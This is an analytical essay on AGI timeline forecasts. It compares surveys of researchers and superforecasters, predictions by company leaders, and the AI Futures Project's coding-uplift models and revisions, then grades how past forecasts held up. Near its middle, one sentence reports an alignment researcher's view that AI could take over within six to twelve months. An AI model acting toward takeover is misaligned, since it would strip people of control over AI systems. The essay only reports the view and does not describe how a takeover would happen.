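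AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers, and published the results in 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The example was the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and it proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. That was less than two years after the survey and about 28 years ahead of the estimate.

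### The LEAP panel

The researchers in these surveys know AI but have no particular record as forecasters. LEAP polls both AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. In spring 2026 it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive and, if it does, a date of 2050. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive, with a median date of 2047.

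The experts' answers imply even odds of AGI by somewhere around 2057. People often quote 2050 instead, which is wrong because it ignores the condition attached to that forecast. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. This estimate is rough, because the two medians may belong to different panelists.

The panel's near-term forecasts soon looked too slow. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

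### What company leaders predict

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within three years. The next month, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said superintelligence was arriving and pointed to 2027 (The News International, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026). He saw AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of this.

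Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but considers the prediction unlikely to come true. Predictions for the years before 2027 would have let outsiders check whether the forecast was on course, but Anthropic made none.

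OpenAI's Sam Altman avoids giving dates. In a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. But he wasn't sure whether to think in terms of a hundred years or a thousand when considering what much smarter models might do and how quickly, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

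These people have an interest in predicting early dates, because their companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power and investors will fund it more readily if they think AGI is close. But they also see models that the public doesn't. In the same podcast, Altman also called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which a company that cared only about growth would hardly want.

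The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its list of nine forecasts for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Unlike most such publications, the report grades its own predictions every year, and it counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The AGI prediction doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so Benaich will have to decide afterwards what would have counted.

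### Extrapolating the automation of coding

The AI Futures Project first forecasts a nearer milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple method for using coding uplift to estimate when this will happen.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast software engineers work, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every *d* months, the wait is

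*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time:

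| Change | Wait in months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

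Nobody has observed the threshold, but the forecast date is not very sensitive to it. Raising it from 20 to 100 adds only a year. The doubling time matters more, because the wait is proportional to it.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. It comes mostly from the two Anthropic staff surveys, seven months apart, that gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

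### The full model

The project's full model forecasts effective compute, accounting for trends in chips and research staff and for AI's own contribution to research. The difficult part is estimating how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, which the project does in three ways.

The original forecasting method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. A forecaster would guess how long a task the Automated Coder could do, such as one that takes a person a year, and work out when the trend would reach that length. AI Futures Project now considers this method seriously flawed because nobody knows what time horizon the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon is enough. The second method bases the requirement on uplift instead.

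The third relies on revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much a company would earn on reaching the milestone and convert that figure into a capability score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

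All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. I am wary of reading much into this agreement because the inputs all came from one person.

The three methods also share a projection of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three forecasts. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

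Each of them then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are later partly because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and partly to allow for unnoticed mistakes. All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

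An Automated Coder would fall short of AGI because it could write all of a company's software and still be poor at law, management or even choosing research projects. The project's closest equivalent to AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between the two milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research. Halstead allowed a 25% chance that unforeseen steps would make the gap at least six months.

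These forecasts can shift by more than a year within months. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced a new model whose dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than those of the model behind *AI 2027*. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give faster growth in time horizons as a main reason in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

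### The November revision

On November 10 the project moved its forecast dates earlier again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that most of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

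These forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

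In one method, they kept the August model but discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations of research skill and of automation at Anthropic gave dates in the second half of 2027, and an extrapolation of self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

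Discarding over 96% of the simulations makes the result depend heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate. It may also mean the model has an error that affects the remaining simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion. They warned readers that the modelling might contain mistakes. They also want an urgent pause in frontier development, which gives them a reason to publish quickly.

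Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that computing power for experiments probably explains much of the speed-up. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more chips. Under one published model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

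Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift, which reached 12 in informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep frontier AI, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. That figure is probably too low because OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI.

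The result of the simple extrapolation depends heavily on the uplift. With a five-month doubling time and counting from October 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2027 if the uplift is 12 and in spring 2029 if it is 1.3.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks that people who were startled by METR's report should have listened to the companies months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possibility of AI taking over within six to twelve months.

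### Why the dates differ

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
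| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. The project expects AI to match top experts about twenty years before LEAP expects it to beat a 90th-percentile professional, an easier standard. LEAP's definition has extra requirements, including a limit on cost and the agreement of most of the panel. But the price of a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, so the cost limit should add a few years at most. The project also assumes that nobody slows AI down, whereas LEAP's panelists had to allow for laws, wars and recessions.

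A larger disagreement is about trends. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But they gave only even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two forecasts together imply that growth will slow to one doubling every two and a half years or more. METR's slowest estimate, for the whole period since 2019, is one every six and a half months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect this slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

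People who agree about the trend in AI research can still disagree about what happens next. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as more of the same kind of progress. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI late usually dispute this step. They think progress in other fields depends on data from outside the laboratory, such as the outcomes of long business projects. METR's report can't settle this disagreement because it covers only AI research at one AI company. Its numbers are consistent with AI mastering AI research in 2027 and management in 2045.

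### How past forecasts did

For the last 18 months, most forecasters have been too slow. Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on whether AGI will arrive by 2030, compared several groups' predictions with what happened, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
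| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on FrontierMath and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

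Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

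Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because a single surprise made many forecasts wrong at once, the record is less damning than it would be if the errors were unrelated. If the trend had reverted, the same people would have looked too optimistic on nearly everything.

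Predicting AI progress too early has a much longer history than predicting it too late. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39.

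Recent predictions by company leaders have been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was writing 80% of the company's code, so Amodei seems to have been early by about a year, at least for his own company.

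Neither list is a fair sample, because one includes only failures and the other picks the most attention-grabbing claims. Even in a fair sample, the only forecasts that can be checked so far are those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early because AGI hasn't arrived. A forecast of 2116 may be far too late, but nobody can show this until AGI exists.

### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

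The best test so far of a whole scenario is *AI 2027*, which its authors grade themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered far-fetched. Its authors had called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

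The average combines very different results, however. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors estimated that AI's speed-up of research, which their AGI forecast depended on most, had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because they later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. Revenue did better. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the leading company.

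A forecaster can also be right about one kind of task and wrong about a similar one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected it to be about four times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The same models could be several years ahead or behind, depending on which kind of work AGI most resembles.

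Correcting LEAP's AGI date for past forecasting errors gives different results depending on which forecasts are used. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It scored 94% about 13 months later, so progress was four or five times as fast as he had expected. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would move their date from 2050 to about 2031. But most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and a correction based on that record would leave the date at 2050.

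Some of the work AGI must do is as easy to check as mathematics, and for that work, forecasters who previously expected progress to be too slow should probably make their dates much earlier. The rest is work that companies haven't yet handed over to AI, even where benchmark scores are high, and a good record on FrontierMath is little help in predicting when they will.
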